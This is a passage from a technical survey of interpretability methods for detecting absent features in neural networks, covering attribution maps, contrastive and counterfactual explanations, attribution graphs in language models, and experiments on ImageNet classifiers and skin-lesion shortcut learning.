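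Hamblin and colleagues introduce two kinds of picture for this purpose. One splits an image into an exciting and an inhibiting component. The other, an "attribution atlas", gives an overview of the different ways images can excite or inhibit a feature. The atlas could help where several unrelated concepts suppress the same unit and a single minimising image would show only one of them.

They also describe a complication caused by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the representations of different features overlap and interfere. This interference can produce the same pattern of positive and negative attribution as a tense image. A negative component may therefore reflect how the network stores its features rather than a concept whose absence counts as evidence.

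### From the spaniel back to the setter

The main objection to non-target attribution is that it explains a different photograph from the one the user asked about. A negative score for a snout on a spaniel explains why the network classified a particular image as a setter only if the snout is missing from that image and adding it there would lower the setter score. A viewer can see whether the snout is missing. But adding it might not lower the score, as in the earlier example with the spaniel's long ears, or might lower it for one setter and not for another.

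Suppose the two-feature network has a third input, s, for a muzzle that stops the snout detector from responding:

y = ReLU(p) − 2 ReLU(q − s − 0.5)

On a spaniel without a muzzle, Integrated Gradients still gives q a score of −1. The absence of a spaniel's snout contributes 1 for a setter without a muzzle. It contributes nothing for a setter wearing one, because the detector would stay inactive even if the snout were added. Non-target attribution on the spaniel is the same in both cases, since the calculation doesn't use the setter's photograph.

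Hesse and colleagues acknowledge a related assumption. Treating a negative attribution as evidence of an encoded absence presumes that something neutral would replace the concept if it disappeared. If a setter's snout replaces the spaniel's instead, the class score rises by 2, as in the earlier comparison of the two breeds, but the negative attribution on the spaniel measures only the half of that rise that comes from losing the spaniel's snout.

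One way to bring the original photograph back into the explanation is to use it as the reference input. Applying Integrated Gradients to the spaniel (0, 1) with the setter (1, 0) as the reference gives both features −1, which reverses the signs of the scores from the earlier comparison of a setter with a spaniel. This version concerns a particular setter, but it has the same problems as any comparison between two photographs, including snouts that occupy the same pixels.

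The alternative is to add the snout to the setter, as in the insertion control. On the altered input, (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros gives p a score of 1 and q a score of −1. But once the altered input exists, the user can run the network on both versions and see the setter score fall from 1 to 0. Attribution is still useful for the earlier step of finding the snout among everything that appears in photographs of other classes. The insertion then shows how much the snout's absence contributes to a particular setter's score, but a careless insertion can give the wrong value. Pasting the spaniel's snout over the setter's, for example, would change both features and lower the score by 2 instead of 1.

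Non-target attribution is therefore better suited to questions about a class or a unit than about one photograph. It can support the claim that spaniel snouts tend to count against "setter", but we need at least one test on this photograph of a setter to say that their absence mattered here.

### Noise, shared units and the number of classes

Hesse and colleagues warn that negative non-target attributions do not guarantee an encoded absence, because attribution maps can be noisy. Noise can arise because a deep network's gradients can change erratically between nearby inputs. They therefore recommend combining the maps with the search for minimising inputs, and report that noise did not meaningfully affect their applications.

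Their basic method also assumes that each concept corresponds to a single unit, although a concept may involve many units at once. The definition of an encoded absence extends to this case if a direction in the layer replaces the unit. For a direction v of length 1 and the layer's pre-activations z(x), the activation along the direction is

a(x) = v · z(x)

The direction encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers a(x). The same attribution and minimisation methods then apply, but someone must first find directions that correspond to meaningful concepts, which is an active area of research.

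Symmetric or unbounded activation functions create a different ambiguity. A tanh unit could represent the presence of a snout with −1 and its absence with 1. Minimising that unit would produce a snout, but the unit's low value would represent the snout's presence. Hesse and colleagues caution that someone who misreads such a unit could correct a model wrongly. Class scores do not have this problem, since a higher score always favours the class.

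The computation required grows quickly with the number of classes. In the two-class skin-lesion experiment, non-target attribution roughly doubled it. With 1,000 classes and one photograph of each, target attribution requires 1,000 maps, but explaining every other class on every photograph requires another 999,000. At 20 to 300 gradient calculations per map, Integrated Gradients would need about 20 million to 300 million calculations. A network without biases would need only one gradient calculation per map, or 999,000 for the additional maps.

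Hesse and colleagues suggest using minimisation to choose which images to explain. They tried this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 2,048 channels in its penultimate layer. For each channel, they found the ten patches that activated it least and ran non-target attribution on the photographs that contained those patches. The average negative attribution was 178.25, compared with 112.44 for ten random photographs.

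The shortcut thus selects photographs with more inhibition. Some increase was expected, because the selection favours low activations and Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference in activation from the reference. The result does not show whether the negative scores fall on the suppressing patch or elsewhere in the photograph. The random photographs had 63% as much negative attribution as the selected ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that some of the random photographs contain similar suppressing features and that Integrated Gradients is noisy, but the averages cannot separate these explanations.

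## The view that the missing feature has to be searched for

Non-target attribution finds a spaniel's snout only if one of the chosen photographs contains a snout, and attribution with a reference input finds it only if the reference contains one, so someone has to decide which things might be missing. A photograph of a setter also lacks a teapot, a saddle and countless other objects, and no attribution method has a list of them to score. Some researchers therefore search for an addition to the input that would change the output, and conclude that its absence partly explains the original output.

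Even an accurate score for every pixel would not replace the search, because a missing feature is usually a combination of pixels. One white pixel does not make a handwritten 3 look like a 5, but a row of them can. The spaniel's snout and long ears in the earlier example also lower the setter score only in combination. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶.

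### The smallest addition that changes the prediction

Dhurandhar and colleagues carry out this search with their contrastive explanations method. For an input x₀ that the network assigns to class t, the method looks for the addition δ that minimises

c × max{sₜ(x₀ + δ) − maxᵢ≠ₜ sᵢ(x₀ + δ), −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

Here sᵢ is the score of class i, and c, β and γ weight the terms. The resulting δ is the pertinent negative.

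- The term with c encourages a change of class. It compares the score of the original class with the score of its strongest competitor, and stops falling once the competitor leads by κ.
- The terms β‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₂² keep the addition small. The sum of absolute values, ‖δ‖₁, favours additions that leave most pixels unchanged, and the sum of squares, ‖δ‖₂², discourages large changes to any one pixel.
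- The term with γ keeps the altered image close to the data. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on digits reconstructs digits well and other patterns badly, so the error is larger for images that do not look like digits.

The method can only increase pixel values, so on a black background it can add to a digit but not erase any of it. A companion search, which can only delete, looks for the smallest part of the digit that still produces the same prediction.

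The search starts from δ = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of every term except β‖δ‖₁, and move δ a small distance in the direction that lowers their sum.
2. Move each entry of δ towards zero by β, stopping at zero.
3. Set any negative entries to zero, so that only additions remain.

Dhurandhar and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of c and kept the smallest addition that changed the prediction. This takes about 9,000 gradient calculations per image, far more than Integrated Gradients needs. The search relies on backward passes, as ordinary attribution does, but it recalculates the gradient after each change to the input, when gates that were closed on the original image may have opened.

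Suppose the setter score in the two-feature network, y = ReLU(p) − 2 ReLU(q − 0.5), competes with a spaniel score fixed at 0.5. On (1, 0), the setter leads by 1 to 0.5. The scores tie when q reaches 0.75, so any larger q changes the prediction. The search finds how much of the feature is enough to change the prediction, but it does not measure what the absence contributes to the setter score, which is still 1.

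The gradient search would not find this addition. At δ = 0, the gate of q's detector is closed, so the gradient of the class term is zero and does not move q from zero. Increasing c does not help, because c only multiplies this zero gradient. The autoencoder term might move q, but it contains no information about the classifier.

The search does work if the spaniel score responds to q from the start. If that score is 0.5 + q, the search increases q until the two scores tie at q = 0.5. The setter score is still 1 there, so the change in prediction comes entirely from the spaniel score. A pertinent negative therefore does not show by itself that the setter score encodes the absence. Running the network on the altered image would show whether the setter score has fallen.

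### Digits, invoices and brain scans

The digit classifier in the 2018 experiments had a test accuracy of 99.4%. The search found a bar that turns a 3 into a 5, a line that turns a 4 into a 9, a loop that turns a 1 into a 6, and an addition that turns a 0 into an 8. Neither layer-wise relevance propagation nor LIME highlighted the bar missing from the 3. LIME scores segments of the existing picture, and a missing bar may not match any of them. The comparison is better evidence that the methods serve different purposes than that the search is more accurate, because neither of the other methods is designed to propose an addition.

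The method is easier to interpret when each feature has its own input and zero clearly means absence. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested this with a network that rates company invoices as low, medium or high risk. Its inputs include events such as a vendor being registered with the company or having an official business number. For one high-risk invoice, these two events were the pertinent negatives, and an expert agreed that the risk would have been somewhat lower if both had been present. Across 45 invoices, the experts accepted 94.7% of the explanations based on absent events. Relevance propagation and LIME had no comparable output for absences.

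An invoice rated as medium risk could have moved to low or high risk. The smallest change led to high risk, so the search reported only the missing event that would have raised the rating and left out those that would have lowered it. Similarly, an explanation for a setter might mention a feature of the closest competing breed and omit the spaniel's snout, even if the snout would lower the setter score by more.

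In a third experiment, the inputs were the strengths of connections between brain regions, and the model classified people as autistic or not. For all five people it classified as autistic, the missing connections most often involved the default mode network, a group of brain regions, which is consistent with earlier research. But the model's accuracy was only about 61%, and agreement with earlier research is a weak test of whether an explanation describes the model.

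### Likeness to adversarial examples

A small change that flips a classifier's prediction may also produce an adversarial example, an altered image that looks almost the same as the original to a person. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is closely related to adversarial attacks, but point out that most attacks can both add and delete, while their search for pertinent negatives can only add.

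This restriction helps with interpretation, but the addition can still be something unrecognisable, such as a faint scatter of grey pixels. Adding the pertinent negative was reported to change the prediction in 100% of cases on all three datasets. This does not rule out unrecognisable additions, because the search selects additions that change the prediction, and a successful adversarial example would also change it.

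The autoencoder is the main protection against meaningless additions. Dhurandhar and colleagues found the results without it "quite convincing", but the line that turns a 4 into a 9 was much more pronounced with it. When the method turned a 0 into an 8, the autoencoder added pixels that made the two loops more similar in size. These additions are easier to recognise, but part of their shape comes from what digits usually look like, and a fainter or less complete line may be enough to change the classifier's prediction.

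If a network responds to a scatter of grey pixels, an explanation that hides this would be misleading. Someone checking a model for errors might therefore want to compare the results with and without the autoencoder. A large difference would suggest that the recognisable version describes the data better than it describes the classifier.

### When brightening a pixel is not adding something

The digit experiments treat black as absence, but a black pixel in a photograph may be part of the object. Hesse and colleagues object that when such pixels are replaced, it may be unclear whether the network relied on the black pixels or on the absence of what replaced them. Dhurandhar and colleagues had suggested treating the most common pixel value in a colour image as the background, and any change from that value as an addition.

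Several of the same researchers later found pixel addition inadequate for colour images. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*, point out that brightening a dark object on a light background, such as a dark dog in snow, can make it disappear, although the method counts this as an addition. Even when the final image looks realistic, a person may not recognise anything in the difference between it and the original.

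Their method defines addition through concepts. It uses a set of functions gᵢ, each of which measures how strongly one concept is present in an image. A generative model then produces candidate images x, and the objective contains two new terms:

γ Σᵢ max{gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(x), 0} + β Σᵢ |gᵢ(x)|

The γ term penalises the loss of any concept that was in the original image, and the β term discourages adding more concepts than necessary. Other terms encourage a different prediction and keep the new image close to the original, both in its pixels and in the generative model's internal description of it. The search uses 1,000 steps of subgradient descent to change this internal description instead of the pixels.

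For photographs of faces, Luss and colleagues trained a classifier for each labelled attribute, such as black hair or high cheekbones. They had no such labels for skin lesions, so they trained a generative model to describe the images with a small set of factors and used the factors that people could interpret. A study with 200 participants found evidence that the explanations were useful, but it did not test whether the search had found every important absent feature.

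The search can now add a visible object instead of brightening pixels, but only if the object is among the listed concepts and the generative model can produce it. If nobody lists a spaniel's snout, the method cannot identify it as missing. Adding a spaniel's snout also replaces the setter's. The γ term will penalise this exchange if both snouts are listed, but if only the spaniel's is listed, the method will treat the exchange as a pure addition.

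### Why swapping patches does not isolate an absence

The added feature can come from a real photograph instead of a generative model. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) take an image to explain and a second image, the distractor, that the network assigns to another class. They search for the smallest set of regions that, when copied from the distractor into the first image, changes the network's prediction to the distractor's class. In one example, giving a crested auklet the beak of a red-faced cormorant makes the network more confident that the bird is a cormorant.

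The method works on a grid of cells in one of the network's later layers, where each cell describes part of the image. For each cell of the original image, the swap is

new cell = (1 − a) × original cell + a × distractor cell

with a = 1 for a swap and a = 0 otherwise. A grid of 16 × 16 has 256 cells, so there are 256² = 65,536 ways to make a single swap. Goyal and colleagues choose the best one, keep it, and repeat until the prediction changes. They also developed a gradient-based version that needs fewer evaluations on average. On photographs of birds, it found the same solution as the exhaustive version in about 80% of cases.

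The result is ambiguous because, under the formula, the original cell disappears completely when a = 1. If that cell contained a setter's snout and the distractor cell contains a spaniel's, the swap removes one snout and adds the other, changing (1, 0) to (0, 1). The table gives three possible setter scores and the effect of adding the spaniel's snout without removing the setter's.

| Setter score | Original (1, 0) | After the swap (0, 1) | After adding only (1, 1) |
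|---|---|---|---|
| 2p − 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 − 2q | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| p − q | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The score 2p − 1 depends only on the presence of the setter's snout, 1 − 2q depends only on the absence of the spaniel's, and p − q depends on both. The swap changes all three scores by the same amount, but the addition changes each by a different amount. Hesse and colleagues make this objection in general terms, and their test on the green-pixel network had the same result.

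Later improvements to these explanations do not necessarily remove the ambiguity. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) requires the two regions to show the same part of the object, so that a beak replaces a beak and not a wing. Its explanations were 27% more consistent in this respect than those of a competing method, and matching the parts makes the comparison easier to follow. But each added part then replaces its counterpart, which is the case where presence and absence are hardest to separate.

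Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, use a generative model to repaint only a region the user chooses. Repainting a region that contains a snout has the same ambiguity as a swap, but repainting one that contains only background that does not affect the class is close to a pure addition. The method would suit a missing coloured patch on a skin image better than a missing snout.

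### Inactive features in language models

Researchers have met a similar problem inside language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its units, like those of image classifiers, often respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network to reproduce the output of some of a model's layers using a much larger set of units, which they call features. Training keeps most features inactive on any given text, and many of the active ones correspond to recognisable concepts. The largest set for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku contained 30 million features, of which about a hundred are typically active at each token.

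An attribution graph shows how the active features produce one output. The strength of the edge from a source feature s to a later target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) is the rate at which the target's pre-activation changes with the source's activation, while certain other parts of the model stay fixed. This is gradient times input again, with features in place of pixels, so every edge from an inactive source is zero. The graphs also leave out inactive features as targets, so they do not show what kept a feature inactive.

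Neuronpedia, an online platform for this kind of research, reports that several groups have since built attribution graphs for open models and reproduced many of the original findings.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with features that lead the model to say it cannot answer a question. These "can't answer" features are active by default, and features that represent known people or things suppress them. A simplified version is

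u = ReLU(1 − 2k)

where u is the activation of a "can't answer" feature and k is the activation of a known-entity feature. When someone asks which sport the basketball player Michael Jordan plays, k = 1 and u = 0, so the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin gives k = 0 and u = 1, and the model says that it does not know.

Neither question's graph shows that k inhibits u. On the Batkin question, the lack of recognition keeps u high, but the edge from k to u is 0 × (−2) = 0. On the Jordan question, u is inactive, so the graph does not include it. If a researcher adds u by hand, the edge from k is 1 × (−2) = −2, which shows why u is inactive. Likewise, in non-target attribution, an inhibitor becomes visible on an input that contains it.

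The researchers found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known entity and one with an unknown entity, and looking at features active on at least one prompt in the pair. They then tested the explanation by artificially activating the known-entity features on the Batkin question. The model named an apparently random sport, which is good evidence that the features' inactivity had mattered.

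Changing a surname is also a swap, so a change in the output alone does not show whether the model responds to the absence of a familiar name or to the presence of an unfamiliar one. In this case it responds to both, because features for unfamiliar names also promote the "can't answer" features. The signed edges in the two graphs can separate these influences.

### Finding features that are close to active

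The paired prompts worked because the researchers already suspected that recognising a name was important. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a general limit of their method, which assumes that only active features are involved, even though a suppressed feature's inactivity "may be key to the model's response". A researcher can add particular inactive features to a graph, but must first have a hypothesis about which of the millions to add. One of the main attractions of the method was that it allowed exploration without one.

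They suggest looking for inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that setting one active feature to zero would activate them. In the simplified example, removing k on the Jordan question raises the pre-activation of u from −1 to 1, so the search finds u. But if two known-entity features, k and m, both suppress u, so that u = ReLU(1 − 2k − 2m), removing either one still leaves the pre-activation at −1. Finding u would then require removing both, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features.

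One can also look at the weights between features, which do not depend on a particular prompt. The weight of −2 from k to u exists whether or not either feature is active. However, many weights result from interference between features and have little meaning. One way to remove these is to keep only connections between features that are often active together, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that this would also discard important inhibitory connections, because an inhibitor that always suppresses its target is never active at the same time as the target.

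Later researchers have made progress on parts of this problem. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) distinguish inactive features that the input doesn't drive from those it drives but other features suppress, and they propose a score for finding the suppressed ones. Their score is well suited to finding the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question. It would not help with a spaniel's snout on (1, 0), where q's detector is inactive because nothing drives it. Searching for features one ablation away would not help either, since removing something from the setter would not activate the snout detector.

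Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, solve the problem of inactive targets in attribution graphs for text-to-image models by explaining the target feature's pre-activation, which remains informative when it is negative. Source features must still be active to receive an edge. In the graph of a cat feature, they found a feature that is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features, which suggested that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs.

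Mazur and colleagues tested this on 12 scenes with three random starting points each, giving 36 pictures of dogs. Reversing the suppressing feature's effect never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 pictures but produced only one cat. Doing both produced 13 cats, but this test also used different strengths, so it does not isolate the suppressor's contribution, as they acknowledge. Reversing the suppressor's effect alone may have failed because a negative edge can be one of many reasons a feature is inactive. Removing a contribution of −2 makes no visible difference if the pre-activation is −10.

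Inhibition also affects which words a language model connects. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in a text to another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split the score that controls each connection into contributions from pairs of features. When a question states that a banana is yellow, the combination of "banana" and "yellow" raises the scores of heads that respond to agreement and lowers the scores of heads that respond to disagreement. The negative contributions help explain why the disagreement heads stay inactive. But researchers still have to look through the contributions to find such effects, because Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

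### What each search presupposes

Each search considers a limited set of candidates instead of the endless list of absent features. The table compares what someone must supply before each search and which absent features the search can miss.

| Search | What it needs beforehand | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest pixel addition | A pixel value that means "nothing" and, usually, an autoencoder | Features behind closed gates, and absences that matter for more distant classes |
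| Addition of listed concepts | Measures of the concepts and a generative model | Any concept that is not listed |
| Patch swapping | A distractor image from another class | The difference between losing one feature and gaining another |
| Paired prompts | A guess about which difference between prompts matters | Features that are inactive on both prompts |
| One ablation away | A trained set of features | Features that nothing drives, and features with several sufficient suppressors |

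Pixel addition requires the fewest assumptions about which concept is missing, but depends most on the autoencoder to make the result recognisable. A list of concepts makes the result easier to understand, but excludes anything its author did not think of. A trained set of features lies between these. Nobody has to name the features in advance, but a concept that training did not capture cannot appear in the graph.

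A search for an addition runs the network on the altered input, so a successful search directly shows that the addition changes the prediction. Searches through internal features produce hypotheses, which researchers then test by activating or suppressing the features. With either method, a failed search is weak evidence that no such feature exists. For example, the gradient search on the two-feature network finds nothing when the spaniel score is fixed, although adding a spaniel's snout would change the prediction.

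## Whether trained image classifiers rely on absent features

If trained networks classify photographs almost entirely by what the photographs contain, a heatmap loses very little by omitting absent features such as the spaniel's snout, and the reference inputs, new backward rules and searches solve a minor problem. The green-pixel network learned to encode an absence, but it was tiny and trained on artificial images. The main evidence for larger classifiers comes from Hesse and colleagues, who tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on images of skin lesions.

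### Why inhibition might not be evidence

Trained networks contain many negative weights, and some functions require them. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a banana detector, which is of little use if it also responds to ducks' bills. But a negative weight can prevent such mistakes without making the absence of a duck count as evidence for a banana.

Hamblin and colleagues doubt that a unit's least activating images reveal much about its role, since the ReLU sets every negative pre-activation to zero, so later layers get no information about how far below zero it was. The images are also hard to interpret. In the first convolutional layer of InceptionV1, they look roughly like the most activating images with the colours reversed, but in late layers the two sets seem unrelated. In an experiment by Hamblin and colleagues, people shown the most activating images could learn to pick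 out a least activating one for the first layer but not for later ones.

Superposition is another possible source of inhibition. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs, a task that needs 12 hidden units. With 12 units, each input affected only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6 units, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects largely cancelled.

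### Pasting suppressing patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues avoid the first of these problems by measuring inhibition in photographs that strongly activate a unit, so that there is positive activation to reduce. They studied the last layer before the classification layers in two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In the convolutional networks, this layer consists of channels, each with a value at every position in the image.

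For each channel, they found the 100 validation images with the highest average activation. They also slid a window over the validation images to find the eight 48 × 48-pixel patches that activated the channel least. They then pasted one of these suppressing patches into a random corner of each of the 100 images. For comparison, they pasted in random patches, which have similar abrupt edges, and patches that strongly activate the channel. The table gives the average activation over all images and channels.

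| Network | No patch | Suppressing patch | Random patch | Strongly activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, a suppressing patch covering less than 5% of the usual 224 × 224 pixel image removes most of the activation, while random patches remove about a tenth. The effect grows with patch size. In VGG19, the average activation falls to 2.14 with patches 32 pixels wide and to −0.38 with patches 64 pixels wide, while random patches of those sizes leave it at 2.84 and 2.41. Using the top 50 or 200 images instead of 100 gives the same pattern.

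Part of the fall may not affect later layers. Suppose a channel has a value of 4 at a dog's snout and 0 in the corner, for an average of 2. If a pasted patch changes the corner's value to −2, the average falls to 1, although the response to the snout is unchanged. A ReLU would turn the −2 into 0 and restore the average to 2. The averages for large patches are negative, which shows that Hesse and colleagues measured the values before a ReLU was applied to them. Their results therefore do not show whether a patch weakens the response to the dog or only produces negative values in its own corner.

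This concern is greater for the vision transformer, which divides a photograph into small squares and computes separate activations for each. Small patches barely changed its summary of the whole image, so Hesse and colleagues used the lowest activation among the squares instead. A single square inside the pasted patch could determine that minimum. The suppressing patches lowered the minimum by 0.10, while random patches lowered it by 0.04.

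Hesse and colleagues also compared four depths of ResNet-50.

| Block | No patch | Random patch | Suppressing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Last | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Relative to random patches, the suppressing patches lower the activation by about 70% in the first block and 80% in the last, but only by 16% and 25% in the two middle blocks. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the absence of simple patterns is informative in early layers, that middle layers mainly build features from what is present, and that the absence of those features becomes useful near the output. However, in absolute terms the activation falls by similar amounts in the first three blocks (0.05, 0.07 and 0.06), so the contrast between the first block and the middle ones appears only in relative terms. The measurements also leave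 out the skip connections, which carry activity forward from earlier blocks.

### How surprising the channel counts are

Compared with random patches, suppressing patches had a statistically significant inhibitory effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50, and 615 of the 768 neurons of the vision transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that networks commonly use missing concepts.

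The counts are less surprising given how the patches were selected. A 48-pixel window that moves 16 pixels at a time has 144 positions on a 224 × 224 pixel image, which gives about 7.2 million candidate patches over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The eight lowest of 7.2 million values will be extreme for almost any channel with some negative weights. The selection does not guarantee the result, because the patches still have to lower the activation in other photographs. But the measure is an average over positions, so a patch that produces very negative values by itself will probably lower the average wherever it is pasted.

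Repeating the test on a network with random weights would show how much of the effect comes from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this comparison for interpretability research in general, and warns that an effect can be large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to photographs in a dead salmon. In a similar example from the paper, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the activations of BERT, a language model, even when BERT's weights were random.

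Hesse and colleagues compare suppressing patches with random patches, but they don't compare trained weights with random ones. If most channels of an untrained network also passed the test, the counts of inhibited channels would still be correct, but they would no longer be evidence that the network learned to use absences during training. Another useful control would be to paste in patches that suppress a different channel, because some patterns may lower many channels at once.

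The content of the patches is better evidence that training matters. Hesse and colleagues selected channels of ResNet-50 that contributed at least 5% of the total attribution for some class, and compared the patches that activated and suppressed them. When a channel detects a class, patches from related classes often seemed to suppress it. For example, one channel responds to Border Collies, and patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppress it. Hesse and colleagues argue that with 1,000 classes, such pairings are unlikely to be a coincidence.

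There is no reason to expect a random network to pair related breeds. But the evidence consists of examples, and Hesse and colleagues picked three of the eight suppressing patches by hand for each illustration. For two of the channels they also show all eight patches, which contain several different concepts. The pattern is also somewhat at odds with Hamblin and colleagues' experiment, in which people could not predict the least activating images in late layers. Perhaps a resemblance between two breeds is easier to notice after seeing both than to predict from one. A count of how often suppressing patches come from related classes, compared with the number expected by chance, would be more convincing than either result.

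### Labels that contain NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, had already described units with logical formulas that include the absence of a concept. They mark the places in a set of photographs where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, then search for a combination of labelled concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that covers nearly the same places. A formula's score is the area it shares with the unit's marked places, divided by the total area the two cover together.

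They applied this to a network that recognises scenes. Of the 128 units they inspected, 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, and 10 of these had the form "A AND NOT B", such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Another unit responded to sports fields in general but not to football fields.

The NOT in these formulas describes where a unit is active, not what lowers its activation. Suppose a unit adds up evidence for water and for the colour brown, and is active only when both are present. "Water AND NOT blue" would describe its activity fairly well. But blue does not inhibit the unit, so adding a blue object to a photograph of a muddy river would leave the activation unchanged.

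Hesse and colleagues tested whether the concept after NOT in a channel's formula suppressed that channel. They pasted in patches containing the concept, using only channels for which the search had found a formula with NOT. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random patches. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15. The labels therefore did not identify concepts that suppressed the channels.

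*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the usual search for formulas may miss the best one. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, and they extend the method to other activation ranges. But a better formula for where a unit is active would still not show what inhibits it.

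The patch experiment, too, is limited by its focus on high activations. Hesse and colleagues' 100 photographs per channel all come from the highest range of activations, which Oikarinen and Weng found accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect (*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*). Inhibition might therefore matter more or less in ordinary photographs.

### Whether the predictions change

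Lower activation in one channel may not affect the network's decision. Hesse and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on every validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For each image, they used gradient times input to find the most important channel in the penultimate layer. They then took the eight patches that most suppress this channel and pasted them along the image's border. The prediction changed for 84% of the images, compared with 8% when they pasted eight random patches in the same places.

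Absence may explain little of this difference. A patch that suppresses a setter channel may show a spaniel, and eight pictures of spaniels can change the prediction by raising the spaniel score, even if the setter score stays the same.

Hesse and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without letting any neuron's activation rise above its value on the original image. The prediction then changed in 8.2% of cases with suppressing patches and in 3.5% with random ones. This measures absence more fairly because the patches can no longer activate detectors for another class and can change the prediction only by lowering activations that the original photograph produced. The remaining difference of 4.7 percentage points is about one correctly classified photograph in 21.

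This figure could be too low. Hesse and colleagues call it conservative because they chose the patches to suppress only one channel per image. The condition also blocks some inhibition. In the two-feature network, y = ReLU(p) − 2 ReLU(q − 0.5), a spaniel's snout lowers the setter score by activating its own detector. If the condition keeps that detector from rising above 0, the score stays at 1, and the experiment misses that the snout's absence supports the setter class. The constrained comparison therefore counts absences that hidden neurons encode, but not those that a class score encodes through a negative weight from a snout detector.

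The 8.2% comes from adding eight strongly suppressing patches at once, more than a typical photograph of a similar breed would contain, so it does not measure how often an absence determines the classification of an ordinary photograph. The experiment shows that inhibition can change some of ResNet-50's decisions, and that its effect is much smaller than the 84% suggests.

### A coloured patch beside benign skin lesions

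Training data can make an absent feature much more important to a classifier. The archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, and many of the benign ones show a coloured patch lying on the skin. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. A network trained on these images can therefore learn that a patch means "benign", that the lack of a patch means "malignant", or both.

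*Interpretations are useful* (2019) describes a way to train a network to ignore the patches by penalising it for giving them importance. After this training, heatmaps no longer highlighted the patches on benign images. But the usual tests cannot show whether a network still relies on a patch's absence, because they include no malignant images with patches. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) explains that researchers traditionally divide the data into benign images with patches, benign images without patches, and malignant images.

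Hesse and colleagues created this missing group. They added an artificial coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one, and trained a variant of ResNet-50 designed for use with attribution penalties. Let T be the average size of the attribution inside the patch for the correct class, and N the same quantity for the other class. They compared three quantities for training to minimise:

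no penalty: classification error

target penalty: classification error + 2λT

both penalties: classification error + λ(T + N)

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the factor of 2 keeps the total weight similar. Every patch in the training data is on a benign image, so T concerns only the benign score. The network can reduce T to zero while the patch still lowers the malignant score. N penalises this effect because it is the non-target attribution for "malignant".

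The table gives the accuracy, averaged over five training runs, on two sets of test images. In the set with the bias inverted, only the malignant images have patches. In the set without bias, no images have patches.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Average, bias inverted | Average, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Target penalty | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
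| Both penalties | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a penalty, the network classified almost entirely by the patch. The target penalty made it much better at recognising benign lesions without patches, but it still mistook 83% of malignant lesions with patches for benign ones. Adding the non-target penalty reduced this to 57%. Since the two penalised versions differ only in which attributions they penalise, the improvement is good evidence that the network trained with only the target penalty had relied on the patch's absence.

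The gain also appeared in two variations. When only half of the training images followed the bias, average accuracy with the bias inverted was 0.41 without a penalty, 0.46 with the target penalty and 0.64 with both the target and non-target penalties. For a vision transformer, the figures were 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60, so the non-target penalty added only 0.04.

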